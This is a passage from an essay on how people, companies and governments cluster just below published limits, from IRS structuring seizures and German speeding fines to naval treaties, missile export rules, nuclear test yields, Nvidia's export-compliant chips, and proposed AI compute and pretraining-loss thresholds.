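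In March 2017 the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, published *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The ABA Banking Journal (2017) gives the main figures. In 83 percent of the sampled investigations from 2012 to 2015, the money came from a lawful source and there was no sign of a tax violation. The government kept $17.3 million from these 231 cases, about $75,000 each. Only 9.4 percent of the investigations involved illegal activity or illegal income. The review also identified 21 cases in which investigators had compromised people's rights.

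In a letter quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the head of the agency's criminal investigators replied that the IRS had never violated the law, because the law doesn't distinguish between lawful and unlawful money. That was true, which is why the case is worrying. Congress wanted the reports to help find criminals, but the offence it created to stop people avoiding them mostly caught people who had committed no other crime.

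The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014. In a statement quoted by JD Supra, the IRS commissioner promised that the agency would no longer seize lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior executive's approval. Congress put a stricter version into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring is still an offence, but the IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to hide another crime.

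In October 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told banks that a cash transaction close to $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a report of suspicious activity. The threshold for reporting cash transactions was still $10,000, although inflation had reduced its value to less than a seventh of what it was in the early 1970s. A Senate bill proposed raising it to $30,000.

These seizures show the risk of treating closeness to a limit as evidence of bad faith. Even where bunching is strong, most people near the threshold may be there by chance. A 40 percent excess of mergers means 140 deals where 100 would be expected, so an agency that punished all 140 would be wrong about five times in seven.

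### Speeding on German motorways

Speeding penalties in Germany rise in steps. From February 2009, a driver caught outside a town at 20 km/h over the limit paid €30, while one caught at 21 km/h over paid €93.50 and received a penalty point. The steps are widely known. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn*, surveyed about 1,000 people with driving licences. Among those who admitted to speeding, 85 percent said they would try to stay just below one of the steps.

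Drivers controlled their actual speed much less precisely. In about 155,000 tickets from motorways with a 100 km/h limit, Traxler and colleagues found 36 percent more drivers than expected at the step 25 km/h over the limit, and 42 percent more at 30 km/h over. They found no bunching at 40 km/h over or above, and no clear gaps above any step. A second set of 290,000 measurements from ordinary roads showed weaker clusters at two lower steps and none at the speed limit. Machines recorded all these speeds, so the clusters can't come from police officers writing down a lower speed as a favour.

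One spike in the German speed data is partly due to rounding. To avoid disputes, the authorities subtract 3 percent from each measured speed and round down, so they record both 133 and 134 km/h as 129. The 42 percent figure corrects for this. Anyone counting training runs after a similar adjustment would have to make the same correction.

Drivers who know where the fine jumps may still fail to stay just below that speed, for several reasons. Speedometers may legally show up to about 13 percent more than the true speed, so a driver who reads 130 km/h may be doing only 115. Only one person in three knew exactly how the 3 percent deduction worked. Many drivers probably also think they are unlikely to meet a camera, so even a large increase in the fine hardly matters to them. At 40 km/h over the limit, a driver already risks a driving ban and may not care about another €80.

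Drivers appear to have responded to the penalties despite the weak bunching. After the 2009 reform raised many of the fines, the share of vehicles caught at more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 3.0 to 2.3 percent, while the clusters stayed much the same. Traxler and colleagues caution that other things may also have changed between the two periods. Being punished may matter more than the size of the fine. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020), a study of more than a million cars, found that receiving a speeding ticket reduced reoffending by 70 percent, while a higher fine had little additional effect.

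### What carries over to AI developers

A large AI developer is better placed than a driver to stop just below a limit. It can calculate a training run's compute in advance, it has staff to study the counting rules, and it knows it could lose a data centre for crossing 10^24 FLOP. If it expects inspectors to catch a violation, it should bunch below the limit at least as readily as the merging companies did. A developer with a small hidden cluster is more like the driver who doesn't expect a camera. It won't declare its run, so it won't appear in the authority's data.

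The authority probably couldn't measure bunching among a handful of developers. If it normally expected one run a year between 8 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, it would still see three or more by chance about one year in twelve. An excess of 40 percent among hundreds of mergers is far stronger evidence. The authority would also have no stable pattern to compare with, because the size of training runs has been changing quickly for reasons unrelated to any treaty.

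Some of the checks that Kepler and colleagues used could still work on a single company. If the authority lowered its limit from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP and a developer cut its planned run from 9.5 × 10^23 to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the limit almost certainly determined the size of the run. The authority could also compare the developer's restricted projects with exempt ones, such as medical models, as Kepler and colleagues did with hotel deals. These checks would show that the developer was responding to the limit, but not whether the smaller run was dangerous.

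The Spanish tax threshold and the merger and cash-deposit thresholds determine whom the government watches, not what it bans, so people who stay below them avoid scrutiny as well as paperwork. The equivalent in MIRI's draft is the 10^22 FLOP threshold above which developers must declare a run. A developer could appear to stay below it by understating its compute, as the Spanish firms seem to have understated their sales, or by splitting one project into several runs, as depositors split their cash.

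MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost roughly $10,000. Thousands of groups could afford one, which might be enough for a statistician to detect bunching. But nobody has to declare a run below 10^22 FLOP, so the authority would have no records of the runs it needed to count.

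## Ships, missiles and AI chips designed to fit published limits

International limits on warships, missiles and nuclear tests, and American limits on AI chips, affected too few designs for anyone to measure bunching. But the engineers usually knew the limit before they started work, and enough of their designs are public to compare with it.

### Cruisers and torpedo boats

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each country's battleships. They limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship used to scout and protect trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit total cruiser tonnage. Britain had recently built cruisers of almost that size and wanted to keep them. Most other cruisers in service were much smaller.

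Within a few years of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, all five signatories were building cruisers close to its limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, because no navy wanted to pay for a ship that a rival's could outgun. The treaty measured "standard" displacement, which left out fuel, so a ship could carry thousands of tons of oil that didn't count toward the limit.

The limit still forced designers to give something up. They could not fit 8-inch guns, high speed and armour thick enough to stop an 8-inch shell into 10,000 tons, so most of the early ships went without the armour. American designers saved more weight than they needed to, and the *Pensacola* came out about 900 tons under the limit. Calfee and Craswell's theory predicts a margin of this kind when people can't be sure whether their conduct will comply. Japan's *Myōkō* class was roughly a tenth over the limit, and Italy knowingly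 let its *Zara* class exceed 11,000 tons. The treaty relied on each navy's own figures and provided no inspectors to check them.

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan added limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, with separate limits for ships with guns larger than 6.1 inches and ships with guns of 6.1 inches or smaller. Japan then designed the large *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns per ship to count in the lighter category. The United States and Britain responded with large cruisers armed with 6-inch guns. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the 6.1-inch guns on each *Mogami*-class ship with ten 8-inch guns.

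The 1930 treaty also exempted small warships from the totals. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, could not exceed 20 knots and carried few large guns, but ships of 600 tons or less were exempt whatever they carried. Japan had little destroyer tonnage left, so it designed the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats at 535 tons. Each had four torpedo tubes and three 5-inch guns, half as many guns as a large Japanese destroyer on less than a third of the displacement.

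This put far too much weight high up in a small hull. On 12 March 1934 one boat, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm less than three weeks after entering service, and 100 of the 113 men aboard died. The navy rebuilt the class with lighter guns, half the torpedo tubes and added ballast. It had planned twenty boats but completed only four, and its next class displaced about 840 tons. The exemption gave the naval staff a reason to fit as much as possible into 600 tons, though they could have asked for fewer weapons and had a stable boat. French and Italian designers also used the exemption, and their boats came out overweight too.

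### Missiles advertised at 280 kilometres

Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders considered 500 kilograms the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres a militarily important distance in smaller regions.

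Several manufacturers have since offered missiles just below these figures. Russia advertises the Iskander-E with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, and Turkey's Khan has almost the same specifications. Russia's own version of the Iskander reaches about 500 kilometres, so a launcher with the export version covers less than a third of the area. India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 kilometres. India joined the regime in 2016 and within a year had tested a version that flew about 450 kilometres.

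A missile's range is shorter with a heavier warhead, so a seller can advertise a short range by quoting the figure for a heavy warhead. The United States and China argued about this in the early 1990s over the M-11, which China was selling to Pakistan. China gave the missile's range as just under 300 kilometres, but that was with a payload of about 800 kilograms.

A seller could keep a missile under the range limit by advertising it with a heavy warhead. Suppose a missile weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, burns 1,900 kilograms of fuel and expels the exhaust at 2.3 kilometres per second. If one ignores air resistance, it can carry 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram warhead and no other change, it flies about 360 kilometres, well over the limit. In October 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", meaning their range with a 500-kilogram payload. This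 kept the exact numbers but stopped sellers from choosing the payload used to measure range. The 280-kilometre Iskander-E still passes, because its advertised payload is already close to 500 kilograms.

The same numbers covered large surveillance drones, which the regime treats as a kind of missile. In 2020 the United States decided to stop applying the near-automatic refusal to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour. By then China, which isn't a member, had sold armed drones to several countries that had wanted American ones.

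### Measuring a 150-kiloton explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibits underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990. The limit ended the largest tests, such as the American explosion of almost 5,000 kilotons under an Alaskan island in 1971. Designers could still test many weapons at full power and others at reduced power. A good number of Soviet tests seem to have been close to 150 kilotons.

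Neither side could measure the other's yield directly. Seismologists measured the magnitude *m* of the shock and converted it into a yield *Y* with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, in which *a* and *b* depend on the local rock. Typical values are 3.92 and 0.81 for the American site in Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmits shocks more efficiently. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan therefore has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. The Nevada formula converts the same magnitude to about 470 kilotons.

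American analysts knew about this difference and corrected for it, but they disagreed about the size of the correction. An error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by more than a third. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists thought the administration's correction was too small, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

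Even with the right formula, individual estimates vary. For many years experts put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, meaning 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The table shows how often an estimate would exceed the limit with an uncertainty of a factor of two and with one of 30 percent, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

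| True yield (kilotons) | Estimates above 150, uncertainty factor 2 | Estimates above 150, uncertainty factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 140 | 42% | 30% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 79% | 98% |
| 250 | 93% | over 99.9% |

With the larger error, a government that carried out twenty lawful tests of 140 kilotons would appear to break the treaty about eight times. Its rival could avoid false accusations by making one only when an estimate exceeded 300 kilotons, but a 200-kiloton test would then go unchallenged about 87 percent of the time. Better instruments make misjudgments much less likely for tests of 100 or 200 kilotons, but only slightly less likely at 140. Averaging many tests reduces the random error but not the error from a wrong correction for the rock, which shifts every estimate in the same direction.

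The two governments dealt with this partly by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, using a buried cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. This method was accurate to about 30 percent, and a 1990 protocol gave each side the right to use it for tests planned above 50 kilotons. By the time the treaty entered into force that December, the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test. Inspectors who had to estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use might face similar disputes, but records from the chips would settle most of them.

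### The 2022 chip limits and Nvidia's A800

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow China's military use of AI. The limits appear in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that met two conditions, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one.

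The first condition concerned calculating speed. An exporter multiplied the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second condition was an interconnect speed (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes per second, which was exactly the A100's speed. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Gaming chips calculate fast but exchange data slowly, so requiring both conditions spared most of them.

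A chip was exempt if it fell below either limit, and Nvidia chose to miss the one that required the smaller sacrifice. Its A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. The limit also covered chips that users could program to reach 600, but Nvidia said users could not do this with the A800. Nvidia announced the chip in November 2022, a month after the rule. It had begun production even earlier, because it had learned roughly where the limits would be from a government letter in August.

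The H800 followed in March 2023. It was a version of the newer H100 with its interconnect speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It scored about 15,800 for calculating speed, more than three times the limit, but was legal because exporters needed a licence only for chips that reached the limits on both calculating speed and interconnect speed. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, said that H800 systems would shorten the training of its largest model from eleven days to four. It was comparing them with its own older systems, so this doesn't show how much faster H100s would have been.

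The best-known product of these chips is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and used as the basis for DeepSeek-R1. According to DeepSeek, its engineers trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. They worked hard to reduce traffic between the chips, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15 percent, for communication. Some of this work would have been useful on H100s too, so the export limit probably accounts for less than the full 15 percent. V3 was close to the best American models of the time.

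### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS announced new limits. According to CSET, a research group on technology and security at Georgetown University, BIS dropped interconnect speed as a criterion, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. BIS believed that chips below the old limits could train AI nearly as well as the restricted ones. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying that chips under the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

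BIS kept the score for calculating speed, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 can match one with a TPP of 4,800, and the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the density limit as a response to such workarounds. Lowering the TPP limit alone would also have covered old chips and gaming chips that officials didn't want to restrict. Density distinguishes new chips from old ones because newer manufacturing fits more calculation into the same area.

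Exporters of some weaker chips needed only an expedited licence, for which they notified BIS and waited 25 days. This applied to data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

By 9 November, 23 days after the new rule was announced, the press had the specifications of three new Nvidia chips for China, each unrestricted and close to a different threshold. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of 2.9. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, just under 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, just under 1,600.

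| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19 | case-by-case review from January 2026 |

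To comply this time, Nvidia made the H20 about 85 percent slower at calculations than the H100. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 2,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, while 2,000 H20s need about 98. But BIS no longer limited interconnect speed and had never limited memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full interconnect speed and faster memory (4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350).

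Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model. To produce each short piece of text for a single user, the chip has to read the whole model from memory. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can do this about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20, though slower at calculating, was therefore better at some of the work, and that work became more important in late 2024, when developers began to release models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, with the combined calculating speed of about 150,000 H100s. Buyers could make up for slow chips by using more of them, as they could under the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, but this took more money and electricity.

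The new limits also covered gaming chips. CSET checked more than 100 chips and found that the rule restricted many more products than those needed to train the most advanced AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card required an expedited licence for China, so in December 2023 the company released a slightly slower version with a TPP of about 4,700, with no clear benefit to national security.

Companies complained that the 2022 rule was hard to follow, even though its limits were exact numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records one comment that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would "over-comply" by stopping lawful trade. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. It also defended giving so little notice in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers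 stockpile equipment and supercomputer parts.

The limits were particularly hard for chip manufacturers to apply. CSET notes that a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC could not calculate TPP or density from a customer's design files and had to rely on what the customer told it. BIS therefore told manufacturers to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a cruder proxy that they could check. In 2024 investigators found that an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, contained a chip TSMC had made for a different customer. In January 2025 BIS told manufacturers to presume that certain advanced designs were restricted unless someone showed otherwise, and in November 2026 it narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

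### From fixed limits to individual licences

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide and capped the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips that many countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

In April the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory speed, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published limits, and it lost about $4.5 billion on stock and orders that it could no longer use. In July the government said that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies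 from buying the chip. Companies can rely on published limits only until officials change them, and these had lasted eighteen months.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 in exchange for what JD Supra describes as a 25 percent fee for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS would consider each application on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20, and its TPP is 6.7 times as high.

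In this case, officials seem to have fitted the limit to existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the H200 at 15,832 and AMD's competing MI325X at 20,800, which is 99 percent of the limit. BIS named both chips in the rule. It also accepted only chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, which made it difficult for a company to repeat the A800 by designing a new chip to fit.

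Exporters could also send China no more than half as many units of a product as they had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, whereas in 2022 BIS had used the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure. Even an exporter that met every condition had no right to a licence.

Few H200s reached China at first. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported in July that a US official had told Congress of only a "very small quantity". In August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By then China's government was the main obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong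 in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any, but gave no reason for stopping.

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. CSET pointed out this gap in 2023 and expected the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to address it within about a year, but BIS took three. In guidance dated May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever those companies operated. A new rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*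 (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to such companies, defined as a combined TPP above 12,000,000. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

By this measure a data centre can rent a Chinese company up to 757 H200s without a licence. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, that many chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 39 days. BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that share work over a network, so that an operator can't get around the limit just by dividing the chips among several buildings. In advice to clients dated the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster recommended that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Companies were already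 getting advice on how to arrange their business around the limit, though separation may also be the simplest way to obey it.

### Successes, failures and missing cases

The A800 and H800 are strong evidence that an exact limit can fail. Both kept the full computing speed of the chips they replaced, and Chinese companies bought them openly for about a year. DeepSeek then showed that good engineers could overcome much of the handicap of a slower interconnect. BIS evidently thought the limit had failed, since it dropped the interconnect test at the first major revision.

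The H20 is harder to classify because it was poor for training but very good for running finished models. Judged by their original concern, the training of advanced models, the 2023 limits were at least a partial success. They also blocked the sale of about $4 billion of A800s and similar chips that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered in 2023 for delivery the following year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

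Smuggling and renting make it difficult to say how much the compliant chips mattered. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, that is around a million chips. A Chinese model trained during these years may have relied more on restricted chips than on compliant ones. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, so closing the rental gap seems to have had an immediate effect.

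The harm a limit does to the regulated party is a poor measure of whether the limit worked. Japan lost a hundred sailors on a boat designed to fit an exemption, but the treaty's other signatories gained no security from that loss. The Soviet Union and the United States gave up tests of several thousand kilotons but kept improving their weapons with tests below 150 kilotons. The missile regime probably came closest to achieving its purpose, since a buyer of the Iskander-E gets a missile that can't quite carry the simple nuclear warhead the regime's founders had in mind for 300 kilometres.

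Historians also tend to write about the limits that people evaded. The *Tomozuru* is a standard example in accounts of the naval treaties, while few mention the 900 tons that American designers left unused. Members of the missile regime rarely publish their refusals, so nobody has a list of the missiles that governments decided not to export. Nor does anyone have a list of the chips that Nvidia would have sold to China without limits. These cases can show how designers work around a number and how quickly they can do it, but not how often it happens or how much worse the arms race would have been without the limit. Other causes also affected the outcomes, including the Depression's effect on naval budgets and Beijing's wish to rely on Chinese chips.

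As with cash deposits, a chip can fall just below a limit without having been designed to fit it. The MI325X's TPP is 1 percent below the limit of 21,000, but AMD had been selling the chip in the United States for more than a year before BIS chose that number. By contrast, the H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below a limit that BIS had already published when Nvidia revealed the chip.

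## Limits on AI training: compute, pretraining loss and capability

Export controls limit the chips a developer can buy. The European Union and several American states also regulate what developers do with their chips, and like MIRI they use training compute as a proxy for danger. These laws impose extra duties on developers that cross a compute threshold but don't ban any training runs, so they are closer to the declaration MIRI's draft requires at 10^22 FLOP than to its ban at 10^24.

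### Compute thresholds in current law

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing one.

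California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer above that level must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since followed with its own law. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a training run would cost about $10 million at the European threshold and $100 million at the American one.

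A developer could try to avoid these duties by using computation that the law doesn't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a 2025 paper by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, identifies four categories of legal gap: fine-tuning a finished model, reusing existing models, expanding them, and using more computation when a model runs instead of when it trains. The natural remedy for the gaps that involve earlier models is cumulative counting, which adds the computation used to make those models to the new model's total. California already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Computation used to run a finished model is harder to deal with because it isn't training. In April 2026, MIRI closed a gap in its own draft by adding a memory criterion to the threshold for registering hardware.

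### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Capable models can also fall below a compute threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

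This doesn't look like near-threshold conduct. A company that sized its models to escape the American laws would train them just below 10^26, as merging companies priced their deals just below the reporting threshold. Many of Anthropic's models were well below 10^26. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to use less computation, because computation is expensive. Since June 2026 it has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would presumably bring more of its own models under the law.

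Better algorithms are a harder problem for a regulator than deliberate evasion. An anti-avoidance rule can reach a developer that splits up a run to stay under a compute threshold. It can't reach one that needs less compute because it has found a better algorithm, since that developer has no improper purpose. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if nothing restrained its internal research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it. But the amount used in a single run has become a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. An authority could instead limit the total compute a company uses for AI research, although it would then have to decide what counts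 as research.

BackslashN calls the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that depends on verifying compute, since small unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the agreement's designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute. If training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, training an equally strong model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

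At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 50,000 H100s would need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 5,000 would need the same time to perform 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten expected detection to get much harder below 10,000 H100s. An authority could therefore probably still enforce a limit near 10^26 operations, but after another tenfold gain in efficiency, facilities it might miss could train models as capable as today's frontier models.

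A gain of that size would also cancel out Anthropic's proposed change to the law. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold ten times lower offsets about two years of progress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the proposal on behalf of smaller developers. A limit of 10^25 alone would affect start-ups that can raise $10 million, but Anthropic proposed the lower threshold only for large developers, and California's revenue test already spares small companies some of the duties. The revenue test can miss a laboratory with rich investors and no product, which can train a very capable model while earning almost nothing.

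Sacks's worry will become more serious as chips get cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Those forecasts may be too high because they rely partly on outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic says people have usually overestimated how much it uses. Even so, a fixed threshold could soon cover dozens of mediocre models while missing some of the best ones.

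Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and expected it to cover about 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit a regulator deciding where to send its few experts. It would not work for a ban, because the limit would rise whenever somebody did a larger training run.

### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Better algorithms defeat a compute limit, so a measure that registers them would help. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns by predicting an enormous amount of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts after this stage. If the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the token that actually came next, its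 loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The pretraining loss is the average over a long text that the model has not seen. Pachocki's term "log-perplexity" means the same thing.

Pachocki regards prediction as the main source of a model's intelligence, and later training mostly as a way of making use of it. If that is right, pretraining loss can reflect a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. Loss can also keep falling after models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests, when those tests are no longer informative. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a shared limit on it could stop a project at that point.

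OpenAI published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The released GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured these on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden change in rate might be a measurement artefact, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts that the change is an artefact.

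Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

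Negotiators may not have much time to agree on the details. At the recent pace, OpenAI's unreleased model is about two and a half months of progress away from 0.7. The same progress would have taken almost a year and a half at the pace of 2022 to 2025. If negotiators took a year to choose a limit, several laboratories might have passed it by then.

The proposal combines an exact threshold with a standard that requires judgement. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed text can check whether its loss is below 0.7. Someone would also have to judge whether researchers have developed a good enough replacement for today's monitors, and the companies waiting to train larger models would have a strong interest in the answer. Pachocki asks for a concrete milestone, presumably for this reason, but doesn't say who would decide when a company has met it.

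### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem with pretraining loss is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many test results into one number, and 机器之心 reports the figures.

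| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
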